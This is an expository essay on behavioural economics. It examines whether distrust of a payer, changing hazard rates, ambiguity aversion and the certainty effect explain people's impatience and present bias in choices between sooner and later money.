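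Psychologists have found that people use the size of a reward to judge how likely they are to get it. *The delay-reward heuristic* (Skylark, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Timothy Pleskac and Ralph Hertwig offered participants a $2 lottery ticket without stating the odds. The prize varied from $2.50 to $100, and people who saw a larger prize thought they were less likely to win it. This is a reasonable guess, since Pleskac and Hertwig also found that larger rewards are less probable in many areas of ordinary life. Even so, people were more willing to play for the larger prizes.

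Skylark and colleagues then tried the same approach on delayed money. They asked 337 Americans to imagine a choice between $10 now and a larger sum whose payment date a printing error had hidden. The typical guess at the delay rose from about 10 days when the later sum was $13 to about 36 days when it was $38. The pattern was the same in a British study with more than 1,000 participants. Participants then chose between the two options, assuming their guess was right. Again, they were more willing to wait for larger sums, even though they had inferred longer delays.

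The experiment shows that people draw conclusions from what an offer leaves out, but participants were guessing when the money would come, not whether it would. In the standard choice, the delay is known and only the chance of payment is unstated. People might extend their suspicion to that chance, as they did with the lottery, but this study did not test that.

There is also reason to doubt that people make such guesses first and then choose based on them. *Inference and preference in intertemporal choice* (Skylark, Farmer and Bahemia, 2021) compared people who estimated the missing delay or reward before choosing with people who estimated it afterwards. Those who estimated first made more optimistic guesses and were more likely to wait. If people just worked out the missing value and acted on it, the order would have made no difference, so the guesses seem to be partly a product of the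 choice. Choosing may also have influenced the confidence of the Tokyo students, whom Takahashi and colleagues asked about it only after they had chosen.

In other parts of the 2021 study, participants chose between 10 now and 18 in 29 days, in dollars or pounds. Waiting offered a return of 80 per cent in a month, and between 69 and 78 per cent preferred to wait. Few participants can have taken the generous terms as a sign of fraud, although the money was hypothetical and the imagined payer was a psychologist running an experiment.

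### Promises that lack credibility

If subjects doubt the experimenter and the experimenter does not know it, he will misread their choices. Cavatorta and Groom (2019), in *Hyperbolic discounting in the absence of credibility*, work out how. They do not model an all-or-nothing default. Their chooser expects the payment to shrink with the wait, through thefts, accidents, bribes to the people who deliver it, or the bad faith of the experimenters. If it shrinks at a constant yearly rate *λ* (lambda), then after *t* years a promised sum *c* is worth

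*c* × e^(−*λt*).

A person who values every dollar equally treats a payment whose expected value falls at a yearly rate *λ* the same as one with a constant chance, at that rate, of not being paid at all, because the expected sum is the same. Her discount rate is therefore her rate of pure time preference plus *λ*, just as distrust adds to the discount rate in Halevy's analysis. The experimenter, who is sure that he will pay, attributes the whole discount rate to impatience.

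Suppose she does not know *λ*, but thinks it equally likely that the promise is perfectly good and that it loses value at 20 per cent a year. Suppose also that she has no pure time preference. She expects to receive about 91 per cent of a payment due in one year, as if she discounted it at 9.5 per cent a year, and about 57 per cent of a payment due in ten years, as if she discounted it at only 5.7 per cent a year. The apparent rate falls because the bad promise loses most of its value over a long wait, so what remains comes mainly from the chance that the promise is good. Economists call a discount rate that falls with the wait hyperbolic, and often take it as a sign of a self-control problem. Here it arises from her doubt about the payer, while her attitude to waiting stays constant.

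Cavatorta and Groom find that risk aversion weakens the effect of doubt. If the chooser has a coefficient of relative risk aversion *η* (eta), doubt adds only (1 − *η*)*λ* to her apparent rate of pure time preference. With square-root utility, for example, *η* is one half, and a payment that shrinks by 10 per cent loses only about 5 per cent of its utility. An experimenter who corrects for the curvature of utility will therefore attribute half as much discounting to impatience. The paper's conclusion wrongly reverses the relationship, stating that more risk-averse people depart further from a constant rate.

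They also conclude that for *η* above 1 the chooser will seem more patient than she is. This is doubtful, because their utility function gives every payment a negative utility when *η* is above 1. Multiplying by a discount factor then makes a later payment look better, so a person with any pure time preference would rather wait even for the same sum. A real person who expected her payment to shrink would surely want it sooner.

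The paper is entirely theoretical and has no data on how much experimental subjects doubt they will be paid. To guard against such doubt, many experimenters delay the sooner payment as well, so that both options depend on a promise. Cavatorta and Groom point out that this removes only the doubts that are the same for every wait, not those that grow with the delay.

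## How the chance of default grows with the wait

Someone who distrusts a payer over one year will probably distrust him more over ten, and her choices depend heavily on how much more. According to *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), the psychologist George Ainslie found in the early 1980s that many people preferred $50 immediately to $100 in six months, but did not prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine, even though the extra wait was six months in both cases. This is an example of present bias, which means being less patient between now and later than between two future dates the same distance apart. Whether distrust can produce present bias depends on how the chance of default grows with the wait.

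### A known and constant hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance of default per unit of time, given that default has not yet happened. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may come first and eat them all. If there is a 5 per cent chance of the crows coming on any day when the berries are still there, the hazard rate is about 5 per cent a day.

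Let *S*(*t*) be the survival probability after a wait of *t*. If the hazard rate is always *h*, each moment of waiting removes the same fraction of whatever chance of payment remains, so

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*).

At 6 per cent a year, a promise has a 0.942 chance of surviving one year and a 0.549 chance of surviving ten.

For someone who values every dollar equally and has no pure time preference, the discount factor equals the survival probability. A constant hazard rate therefore gives exponential discounting, in which each further year of waiting multiplies the value of a payment by the same number, here 0.942.

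Such a person makes the same choice when both dates move back equally. Suppose she can have $100 after *T* years or $110 a year later. If $100 again grows to $104 in her savings account, she waits if

110 × *S*(*T* + 1) > 104 × *S*(*T*).

Dividing both sides by *S*(*T*) leaves 110 × e^(−*h*) > 104, which does not contain *T*. At a hazard rate of 6 per cent the left side is $103.59, so she takes the $100 whether it is due today or in ten years. She would wait only if the rate were below 5.6 per cent, the continuous rate at which $104 would grow to $110 in a year. This is a case of a general rule, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) applies the rule to choices over time in biology, economics and machine learning.

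A known, constant hazard rate can thus explain why someone takes $100 today, but it cannot explain Ainslie's result.

### A constant but unknown hazard rate

A person who has just met the payer can hardly know the hazard rate. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out what follows if the rate is constant but she is unsure of its value. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out the calculation. It starts from an exponential prior, a belief in which low rates are likelier than high ones:

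*f*(*h*) = (1/*m*) e^(−*h*/*m*).

Here *m* is the average rate she expects. If *m* is 6 per cent a year, she thinks the true rate is equally likely to be above or below 4.2 per cent, and has a 5 per cent chance of being above 18 per cent.

To find the survival probability, she averages e^(−*ht*) over all possible rates, weighting each by its probability:

*S*(*t*) = ∫ (1/*m*) e^(−*h*/*m*) e^(−*ht*) d*h* = (1/*m*) ∫ e^(−*h*(1/*m* + *t*)) d*h*.

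The integral of e^(−*ah*) from zero to infinity is 1/*a*, so

*S*(*t*) = (1/*m*) / (1/*m* + *t*) = 1/(1 + *mt*).

This is the hyperbola that psychologists fit to people's choices about delayed rewards. With *m* at 6 per cent, it compares with a known rate of 6 per cent as follows.

| Wait | Survival, known rate | Survival, unknown rate | Expected hazard rate if the promise has survived, unknown rate |
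|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.942 | 0.943 | 5.7% |
| 5 years | 0.741 | 0.769 | 4.6% |
| 10 years | 0.549 | 0.625 | 3.8% |
| 20 years | 0.301 | 0.455 | 2.7% |
| 50 years | 0.050 | 0.250 | 1.5% |

The two columns of survival probabilities barely differ after a year, but after 50 years the promise is five times as likely to be good if the rate is unknown. As in Cavatorta and Groom's model, this is because riskier promises tend to fail sooner, so those that survive a long wait tend to be the safer ones. Suppose 500 of 1,000 promises have a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year and the other 500 have a rate of 10 per cent. After ten years, about 409 of the safer promises are still good, but only 184 of the riskier ones. The average hazard rate among the survivors has fallen from 6 to 4.5 per cent, although no single promise has become safer. *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal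 Preferences* (Luhmann and Bixter, 2014) reports an experiment in which students thought a state of affairs more likely to continue the longer it had already lasted, which fits this reasoning.

Under Sozou's formula, the woman with savings at 4 per cent no longer makes the same choice at every date. The $110 in a year is worth 110 × 0.943, or $103.77, on average. She takes the $100 today because it would grow to $104 by then. But a promise that has lasted ten years has a 0.964 chance of lasting an eleventh. If the choice is between $100 in ten years and $110 in eleven, she compares $104 with 110 × 0.964, or about $106, and chooses to wait. Delaying both payments by eight months is enough to change her choice. The delay needed depends on how much she distrusts the payer, and would be nine years if she expected an average default rate of 12 per cent.

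Sozou's formula can also reproduce Ainslie's result, but only if people are extremely distrustful. Someone who values every dollar equally will prefer $50 now to $100 in six months only if she thinks default within six months is more likely than not. Under the formula, this requires an average hazard rate above 200 per cent a year, or about 17 per cent a month. If her utility is the square root of the payment alone, the average must still be at least 83 per cent a year, which means a 29 per cent chance of default within six months. An unknown hazard rate therefore explains the direction of the change between the two choices, but distrust of an ordinary payer is too weak to explain its size.

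The exact hyperbola depends on the exponential prior. Tannira and Bettencourt use a more general family of beliefs, the gamma distribution, which gives

*S*(*t*) = (1 + *mt*/*n*)^(−*n*).

A larger *n* means the chooser is more confident about the rate. Sozou's formula is the case where *n* is 1, and the general formula approaches exponential discounting as *n* grows without limit. With *n* at 4 and *m* at 6 per cent, a promise has a 0.572 chance of surviving ten years, much closer to the figure for a known rate than when *n* is 1. Any uncertainty about a constant rate makes the expected rate fall with the wait, but it falls only slightly if the chooser is nearly sure.

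Cavatorta and Groom show that the expected rate starts at the average of the rates the chooser considers possible and falls towards the lowest of them as the wait grows. Someone who is certain that every payer has at least a 2 per cent chance of defaulting each year will not discount at less than 2 per cent a year, however long the wait.

Pure time preference, which Omar Azfar added to Sozou's model in 1999, raises the floor of the discount rate further. If the chooser has a pure time preference of 3 per cent a year and expects an average hazard rate of 6 per cent, her overall discount rate is 9 per cent at first, about 6.8 per cent after ten years, and never below 3. Her discounting cannot follow an exact hyperbola, because a hyperbola's discount rate falls to zero. Cavatorta and Groom derive a belief that would produce an exact hyperbola, but their formula contains the length of the wait,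 so the chooser would have to hold a different belief about the same payer for each possible payment date.

### Other reasons for the hazard rate to fall

Halevy proves that a person with a constant rate of pure time preference becomes less impatient about distant dates if and only if the hazard rate she perceives falls with time. The underlying hazard rate need not be constant. He thinks the perceived rate commonly falls in dealings between people. For example, if you still know where an acquaintance lives a year from now, you will probably still know a week after that.

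His simplest example has two kinds of promise, those that are always kept and those that never are. If the chooser thinks 6 per cent are never kept, the $110 in a year is worth $103.40 on average. That is not enough to make her wait a year, so she takes the $100 today. If the payments are due in ten and eleven years, both carry the same 6 per cent risk, so the risk doesn't affect her choice and she waits for the larger one. Any promise carries the full risk, however short the wait, so she would want more than $106 to wait even a week. The section on certainty below describes a similar gap between the present and every future date, but with a different cause.

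These patterns of risk matter for the earlier example of the person who refuses 110 florins in four weeks, which distrust alone explains only if she puts the chance of default at 9.1 per cent or more. If she values every florin equally, the sum that would persuade her to wait a whole year, ignoring interest, depends on how the risk continues:

- at a constant, known hazard rate, at least 345 florins
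- under Sozou's formula, at least 230 florins
- if the only risk is that the promise is one of those that are never kept, at least 110 florins

The last figure is the least demanding. It suits a payer who may be dishonest better than one who might go bankrupt, because the risk of bankruptcy lasts as long as the debt does.

Halevy also tries to extend the argument to death, which is harder because the risk of dying rises with age after childhood. He supposes that people differ in frailty and that nobody knows her own. Each year she survives is evidence that she is robust, so her estimate of her frailty falls while ageing pushes her risk up. For an exponential prior, Halevy's condition is that the hazard rate she expects at the start must be greater than the yearly rate at which ageing increases it. The condition fails by a wide margin in the American life table quoted earlier, where the risk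 for men rises by about 6 per cent a year between 30 and 65, but a man of 30 has a yearly risk of only 0.21 per cent.

Life tables already average over frail and robust people, and the average risk of death rises with age. A person who believed the tables would therefore become more impatient about distant dates. Halevy's argument requires people to be more optimistic about old age than the tables justify, and he cites surveys in which they were. People estimated their chance of reaching a certain age quite accurately but overestimated their chance of surviving from that age to a still older one. Even so, Tannira and Bettencourt note that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in humans and animals.

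### Why a falling hazard rate does not change anyone's mind

Dasgupta and Maskin object that writers use "hyperbolic discounting" for two different things. One is a difference between choices a person makes on the same day, such as taking $100 today over $110 in a year but preferring $110 in eleven years to $100 in ten. The other is a change of mind about a single pair of options as their dates approach. In their example of this, taken from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, most people in February would rather do seven hours of unpleasant tax work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches, they tend to put it off.

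Sozou's model accounts for the difference between choices, but Dasgupta and Maskin argue that it predicts the opposite of the change of mind. In the tax example, the hazard is the chance that the chore will disappear, perhaps because Congress repeals the tax laws or an accountant brother-in-law offers to do it. If neither has happened by late March, the chance of a reprieve looks smaller than it did in February. The taxpayer should therefore discount the future less and be more determined to get the work done on 1 April.

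The longer a promise survives, the lower its expected hazard rate. If the $100 and $110 promises have lasted ten years, their holder has reason to trust the payer more, and will accept a new offer from him that she would once have refused. But her preference between $100 in ten years and $110 in eleven neither reverses nor grows stronger. That choice matters only if the promise lasts ten years, so she already took that survival into account when she first compared the two payments. After nine years, a promise that is still good has a 0.963 chance of lasting until year ten and a 0.928 chance of lasting until year eleven. The ratio of the second chance to the first is 0.964, the same as it was at the start.

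Halevy proves this in general. A person is time consistent if she has no reason to depart from her earlier plan when she can choose again. In 1956 Robert Strotz showed that, without risk, this requires a constant rate of pure time preference. Halevy shows that a constant rate of pure time preference is also enough when the future is uncertain, whether the hazard rate rises, falls or stays the same, provided that she revises her probabilities correctly. Azfar had already reached this conclusion for a constant but unknown hazard rate.

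Dasgupta and Maskin's main objection therefore stands. Neither Sozou's model nor any other falling hazard rate gives a rational person a reason to change her mind as the date nears. She would do so only if she ignored what she had learned from the promise surviving. If, after ten years, she still expected an average hazard rate of 6 per cent, she would value the $110 at $103.77 and take the $100 after all.

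How serious this is for the default account depends on how often people change their minds. Halevy wrote in 2005 that every experiment he knew of had taken place at a single point in time, so the researchers had inferred changes of mind without observing them. He also cites an experiment by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Arijit Mukherji, who found little demand for ways to commit in advance, which people should want if they expect to change their minds. But familiar cases suggest that people do change their minds, such as Strotz's example of people who set money aside for Christmas and spend it on a summer holiday.

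### Rewards that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin explain such changes of mind by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird must choose between watching a raspberry bush and watching a blackberry bush, which offers more calories but will probably ripen later. Either fruit may ripen early. As the days pass and neither does, the chance of early ripening shrinks, and the bird loses more from this with the blackberries because they offer more calories.

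Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 calories and should ripen on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 120 and should ripen on day 20. On each earlier day, either bush has a 4 per cent chance of ripening, measured from the start, so the raspberries have a 40 per cent chance of ripening early and the blackberries 80 per cent. The crows' hazard rate is 5 per cent a day. Dasgupta and Maskin's formula gives these expected calories:

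| If neither has yet ripened or been eaten | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Day 2 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Day 5 | 80.5 | 77.5 |

The bird should start by watching the blackberries and switch to the raspberries soon after day 2. Without any chance of early ripening, the raspberries would be the better choice from the start, at 60.7 calories against 44.1 for the blackberries.

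The bird is right to switch, so it would gain nothing by preventing the switch in advance. Dasgupta and Maskin add an evolutionary argument to explain regret. An animal can judge the size of a reward and its likely date, but not the odds of its coming early, so it has evolved urges that suit the typical case. These urges mislead it when there is no chance of an early reward.

In experiments by Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and Ainslie, pigeons chose between a small amount of food soon and a larger amount later, both at fixed times. Many that chose the larger amount switched when they could. They could peck a separate key to rule out switching, but few did so often in the early rounds. The pigeons that came to use the key regularly were mostly those that had often switched before. This is consistent with pigeons having a misleading urge and learning to guard against it, but it does not show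 that the urge comes from a history of early rewards.

Dasgupta and Maskin's proof also requires that, at every moment before the sooner date, the larger reward's chance of arriving at that moment is no higher than the smaller one's, but not too much lower. For $100 and $110, the larger reward's chance must be at least ten elevenths of the smaller reward's chance and at most equal to it. If the larger reward could not come early at all, the change of mind could go in the opposite direction.

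People's dislike of uncertain timing is another difficulty for Dasgupta and Maskin's formula. If the hazard rate is constant, a person who maximises expected value should prefer an even chance of payment in one year or three to payment in exactly two, because being paid a year earlier removes more risk than being paid a year later adds. Yet according to *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices*, experiments have generally found that people avoid such gambles. A chance of early payment may therefore attract people less than the formula implies. In any case, someone who promises $110 in a year rarely pays early, so for this choice the explanation has to rely on an inherited urge rather than a reasonable belief about the payer.

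### Waiting as a series of possible disappointments

In the same paper, Chan and Toyoizumi keep the known, constant hazard rate but drop expected utility. They suppose that a person imagines the wait one period at a time. Each period brings a small chance that the promise fails, which would be a large disappointment, and a large chance that it holds, which would be a slight relief. Disappointments weigh more heavily than pleasant surprises of the same size. The person adds up these anticipated surprises over the whole wait and marks down the expected value of the reward accordingly.

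In Chan and Toyoizumi's illustration of the model, the chance of losing the reward is 3 per cent in each period. A reward one period away is then worth only 53 per cent as much as an immediate one, although its expected value is just 3 per cent lower. The eleventh period of waiting reduces the remaining value by only 8 per cent. Total anticipated disappointment grows quickly at first and then levels off, because a reward that will probably never arrive can cause little disappointment in any one period. Discounting shifts from nearly hyperbolic to nearly exponential as the wait grows.

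Because the hazard rate is known, the person learns nothing about the payer when a promise survives. The promise's value depends only on how much waiting remains, so someone who prefers the larger reward when both are far off may switch to the smaller one when it is nearly due. The model can produce this change of mind, which Sozou's cannot, and it does so without extreme distrust. Most of the discounting in this example comes from the strength of the aversion to disappointment, and little comes from the 3 per cent risk. Chan and Toyoizumi chose that strength for illustration and did not estimate it from real people's choices. They also do not say how a person would arrive at the hazard rate or how long a period is.

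## When the chance of default is itself unknown

A bank that has lent to thousands of cardholders knows roughly how many will default next year. Someone who has just met the payer has no such record, and may feel only that the chance of default is between 0 and 8 per cent. Under expected utility, she would average the possible figures, as in Sozou's model, and treat the result like a known default rate, but many people treat a vague risk differently from a known one.

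### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns, each containing 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn has exactly 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. A player who draws the colour she bet on wins $100. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but with either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix.

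No single probability fits these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think that red has less than a 50 per cent chance in the other urn. If she also prefers the known urn when betting on black, she must think that black has less than a 50 per cent chance there too, yet the two chances have to add up to 100 per cent.

Ellsberg attributed the pattern to ambiguity, which depends on how much information a person has, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts. Drawing a few sample balls from the unknown urn reduced people's reluctance to bet on it only a little. Many still preferred the known urn when only 49 of its 100 balls were the winning colour. Savage made such choices and stood by them on reflection, even though his own axioms rule them out. Ellsberg relied on informal questioning, but later experiments confirmed the pattern.

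In one of Ellsberg's examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Adding yellow improves both bets equally, so under expected utility it should not change which bet people prefer.

### Judging a promise by its worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that produces Ellsberg's pattern. A person who knows too little to settle on one probability keeps a set of them, *C*. She works out the expected utility of each option under every probability in the set, and judges the option by the lowest result. For the later option, this is

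value = min over *p* in *C* of [(1 − *p*)*u*(110) + *p* *u*(0)].

The lowest value always comes from the highest default probability in the set.

Suppose the set of possible default chances runs from 0 to 8 per cent, and the chooser values every dollar equally. If she takes the midpoint, 4 per cent, as her best estimate, the promise is worth $110 × 0.96, or $105.60. She waits, because $100 in the bank would grow to only $104. If she follows the worst-case rule, the promise is worth $110 × 0.92, or $101.20, and she takes the $100. She would wait if she knew the chance of default was exactly 5 per cent, because the promise would then be worth $104.50. Under the worst-case rule, a person can refuse a promise that is probably safer than one she would accept.

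A worst-case chooser also needs a larger reward to wait. If she knew the default probability was 4 per cent, she would wait for any sum above $108.33. If she knew only that it was between 0 and 8 per cent, she would need more than $113.04.

Ellsberg thought it unreasonable to look only at the worst case, because that ignores whatever evidence the person has about the other probabilities. His own rule is a compromise:

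value = *w* × (value at the best estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (value in the worst case),

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in her best estimate. He used values of one quarter and three quarters as illustrations. If *w* is one quarter, the promise is worth $102.30 and she takes the $100. If *w* is three quarters, the promise is worth $104.50 and she waits. Getting to know the payer could therefore change her choice even if she still thought 4 per cent the likeliest figure.

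The worst-case rule does not explain present bias. Suppose the yearly chance of default is constant but could be anything from 0 to 8 per cent. Someone who averages over the possibilities discounts at a rate that falls as the wait gets longer, as the previous section showed. A worst-case chooser assumes an 8 per cent yearly chance of default for every wait. If she takes $100 today over $110 in a year, she will also choose $100 in ten years over $110 in eleven.

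### Telling ambiguity aversion from pessimism

A pessimist who is sure the chance of default is 8 per cent also values the promise at $101.20 and takes the $100. Ellsberg distinguished pessimism from conservatism, in which a person gives the worst case extra weight when she decides, without expecting it to happen. The choice between $100 and $110 can't show whether a person is pessimistic or conservative, but a pair of bets can.

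Suppose a third party whom the chooser trusts offers her two bets. One pays $100 in a year if the payer keeps his promise, and the other pays $100 in a year if he defaults. A worst-case chooser values the bet on payment at $92, because she assumes an 8 per cent chance of default, and the bet on default at nothing, because she assumes no chance of default. One of the bets is sure to pay, so anyone who uses one probability and values every dollar equally must value the two at $100 in total. Her values total only $92, so no single probability gives both.

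| Chooser | $110 promise | $100 bet on payment | $100 bet on default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the chance is 5% | $104.50 | $95 | $5 |
| Uses the 4% midpoint | $105.60 | $96 | $4 |
| Pessimist, sure it is 8% | $101.20 | $92 | $8 |
| Worst case of 0 to 8% | $101.20 | $92 | $0 |
| Ellsberg's rule, *w* = ¼ | $102.30 | $93 | $1 |

The test follows from a point that *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) takes from Schmeidler's earlier work. If we measure a person's belief in an event by her willingness to bet on it, her beliefs in the event and in its opposite may add up to less than one.

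Risk aversion can also push the total below $100. A pessimist with square-root utility of the payment alone would value the bets at $84.64 and $0.64. The experimenter can avoid this by asking what known chance of winning $100 would be just as good as each bet. The pessimist will answer 92 and 8 per cent, whatever her utility function. A worst-case chooser will answer 92 per cent and zero.

The value of a bet to the worst-case chooser also depends on what else she holds. The bet on default is worthless to her on its own, but it is worth $8 if she already holds the bet on payment, because the two bets together guarantee her $100. A pessimist would value the bet on default at $8 in either case.

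### Can the rule justify any refusal?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that models of this kind loosen the already modest constraints of standard theory and attribute differences in behaviour to taste. The default account seems especially open to this objection. A person who assigns a single probability to default refuses $150 in a year only if that probability is above 30.7 per cent. Under the worst-case rule, she refuses if she cannot rule out a probability that high, even if her best estimate is 2 per cent. If she cannot rule out that default is certain, she refuses any sum.

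However, the rule constrains a person's choices once her set is fixed. With a set from 0 to 8 per cent, she must accept any payment above $113.04 and put no value on a bet that the payer will default. Refusing $110 fits that set, but refusing $115 from the same payer for the same wait does not. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that only one closed, convex set fits all the choices of a person who satisfies their axioms and is not indifferent between everything. An experimenter who asks enough questions can therefore work out the set and test it on new choices, though a single refusal reveals very little about it.

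The set found in this way may not be the one she has in mind. A person who thinks the chance of default is between 0 and 8 per cent, and follows Ellsberg's rule with *w* at one quarter, makes the same choices as a worst-case chooser with a range from 1 to 7 per cent. The theorem also allows her set to differ between payers or waiting times, so a theorist can still propose a new set for each.

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Gilboa, Schmeidler and two colleagues call a choice objectively rational if every probability in the set supports it, and subjectively rational if only the worst-case comparison does. In the example, refusing $103 is objectively rational because the bank pays more even if default is impossible. Accepting $114 is also objectively rational. The decision depends on how she deals with ambiguity only for sums between $104 and $113.04. The $110 offer is in this range,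 so the worst-case rule can justify refusing it but can't show that accepting it would be a mistake.

Ellsberg imagined a critic asking why the chooser counts the bad possibilities twice, when her best estimate already includes them. He replied that the rule protects her if the estimate is poor, usually at a modest cost. By her best estimate, taking the $100 costs her $1.60 on average. If the chance of default is really 8 per cent, taking it saves her $2.80 on average, but if there is no chance of default, it costs her $6.

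Al-Najjar and Weinstein's most serious objection is that ambiguity-averse people may avoid free information. Ellsberg's three-colour urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A worst-case chooser values a $100 bet on "black or yellow" at $66.67, because 60 of the 90 balls win. Suppose somebody offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, to let her switch from black to red. If it is not yellow, she will switch, because the chance of red is then at least one in three, while black may have no chance at all. But accepting the offer then amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which she values at only $33.33. If she foresees this, she will pay not to be told. Few people would think this sensible, but people may still do it.

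One possible explanation for the choices Ellsberg described is that people apply a habit that serves them well when an opponent can influence the odds. The mix of balls in a sealed urn is fixed, but a payer can decide not to pay, so caution about unknown odds may be more reasonable towards a stranger's promise than towards an urn. It may be much less reasonable when the promise comes from a university.

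Gilboa and Marinacci defend ambiguity aversion as rational, although they call the worst-case account "rather intuitive, if extreme". They argue that a person with no good reason to choose one probability does better to admit it than to base important decisions on an arbitrary number. In Ellsberg's urn, symmetry at least suggests 50 per cent, but no such symmetry singles out 4 per cent as the chance that an acquaintance will default. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede that the standard approach does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

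### Experiments with vague delays

The experiments closest to the standard choice mostly make the date vague and leave payment certain. Weber and Tan (2012), in *Ambiguity aversion in a delay analogue of the Ellsberg Paradox*, asked 179 students to imagine waiting for a parcel travelling from town A to town C through town B. One delivery service takes nine days in total, but nobody knows how long it takes to reach B. The other reaches B in a known time (three, five or seven days), then hands the parcel to the first service for the trip from B to C.

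Students knew the exact delivery time of the second service in B, but only of the first in C. They were more likely to choose each service when its delivery time was certain, just as people prefer known odds in Ellsberg's urns. Fewer students showed this pattern with parcels than when betting on coloured balls, and those who showed it with balls were no more likely than the others to show it with parcels. A person's dislike of unknown odds may therefore be a poor guide to how she reacts to a vague promise.

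*The effect of time ambiguity on choice depends on delay and amount* (Ikink, Roelofs and Figner, 2023) reports two studies in which 194 people in total chose between an imaginary €5 today and a larger sum later. The larger sum would arrive either on an exact date or within a range centred on it, such as 60 to 120 days instead of 90. Vagueness had no overall effect on people's choices. A wider range made people less willing to wait when its middle was 30 days away or less, and more willing when its middle was 90 or 180 days away. The effects were not strong, and some appeared clearly only when the researchers pooled the two studies.

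People dislike vague payment dates when a reward is near but like them when it is distant. This switch doesn't fit the rule that people judge a range by its latest date, which would make them dislike vagueness at every delay. It also doesn't fit the rule that they discount the sum for each possible date and average the results, which would make them like vagueness, but less at long delays. One explanation that Ikink and colleagues favour is that people already regard distant rewards as uncertain, so a vague date seems normal for them but odd for a reward due next week. This is close to the implicit-risk hypothesis, but the studies did not measure how likely participants thought payment was.

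A third study, with 202 people, showed that vagueness has an effect beyond that of ordinary risk. Participants imagined drawing a ball from a bag to decide whether they would receive £100 after 1 day or after 100 days. On average, they preferred a bag with a known half-and-half mix of balls to one with an unknown mix.

In all of these experiments the parcel or money was certain to arrive, so none of them varied ambiguity about payment itself. The nearest evidence is a 2013 study by Onay and others. According to Ikink and colleagues, it showed that people are typically less averse to unknown probabilities in the future than in the present. If the same is true of default, ambiguity should matter less for a payment due in a year than Ellsberg's urns suggest.

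An experimenter could test this by telling one group that the $110 has a 4 per cent chance of not being paid, and another that the chance is somewhere between 0 and 8 per cent. If people use the midpoint, both groups should choose the $100 equally often. If they follow the worst-case rule, more of the second group should take the $100.

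## The special weight people give to certainty

Someone who knows the exact chance that a payer will default faces no ambiguity, but may still prefer the $100 because it is certain. Expected utility theory rules out this certainty effect, so an experimenter can test for it by making the $100 risky too.

### What expected utility forbids

Suppose both options pay only if someone draws a red ball from a bag, and the draw has nothing to do with the payer's honesty. The draw lowers both chances of payment but leaves their ratio unchanged. Under expected utility only that ratio matters, so anyone who took the sure $100 must still take the sooner option.

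The rule is easy to defend because her choice matters only if the ball is red, and in that case she faces the original choice again.

### Putting both payments at risk

Keren and Roelofsma (1995) ran this test in *Immediacy and Certainty in Intertemporal Choice*. They used six groups, including the one described earlier, in which 82 per cent preferred 100 florins (Dutch guilders) at once to 110 florins four weeks later. A second group chose between 100 florins in 26 weeks and 110 in 30 weeks. The other four groups faced the same pairs, but both options had the same reduced chance of payment, either 90 or 50 per cent. The table gives the share who took the smaller sum.

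| Chance of payment, both options | 100 now over 110 in 4 weeks | 100 in 26 weeks over 110 in 30 weeks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 37% | 45 points |
| 90% | 54% | 25% | 29 points |
| 50% | 39% | 33% | 6 points |

Under expected utility, the shares in each column should stay the same. Instead, the share taking the immediate money fell by more than half, while the share taking the smaller sum in the distant pair changed much less and in no consistent direction. Present bias, measured by the gap between the columns, almost disappeared.

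Halevy argues that impatience alone cannot produce this result, even if it is strongest in the present. Someone who prefers 100 florins now to 110 in four weeks should also prefer a half chance of the first to a half chance of the second, whatever her attitude to risk. He argues that people never thought of the delayed payment as certain, so halving the chances removed certainty only from the immediate payment.

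Expected utility can explain part of the result if the stated risk changed people's beliefs. Someone who doubts a promise may take a stated 90 per cent chance to cover every risk, including the payer's possible failure. Her doubt then no longer lowers the value she puts on the later payment, so she switches to it. This could explain the fall from 82 to 54 per cent, but not the further fall to 39, because a stated 50 per cent chance should not remove her doubt any more fully than a stated 90 per cent chance.

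The payments were also hypothetical, as they were when Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman replicated the result in 2005. In one of Epper and Fehr-Duda's experiments, 124 people made a series of choices that showed what sure sum today they valued as much as each offer. A sure $110 in four weeks was worth $70.52 on average, about 29 per cent less than a sure $100 today. With a 50 per cent chance of payment, the $110 was worth $35.46 and the $100 was worth $38.32, a difference of only about 7 per cent. In the distant pair, the larger sum was worth more than the smaller one, with or without the added risk.

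Chakraborty and colleagues note that both pairs of researchers also found the reverse effect, in which delaying sure outcomes made the certainty effect almost disappear. This is what we would expect if people already regard a delayed payment as uncertain.

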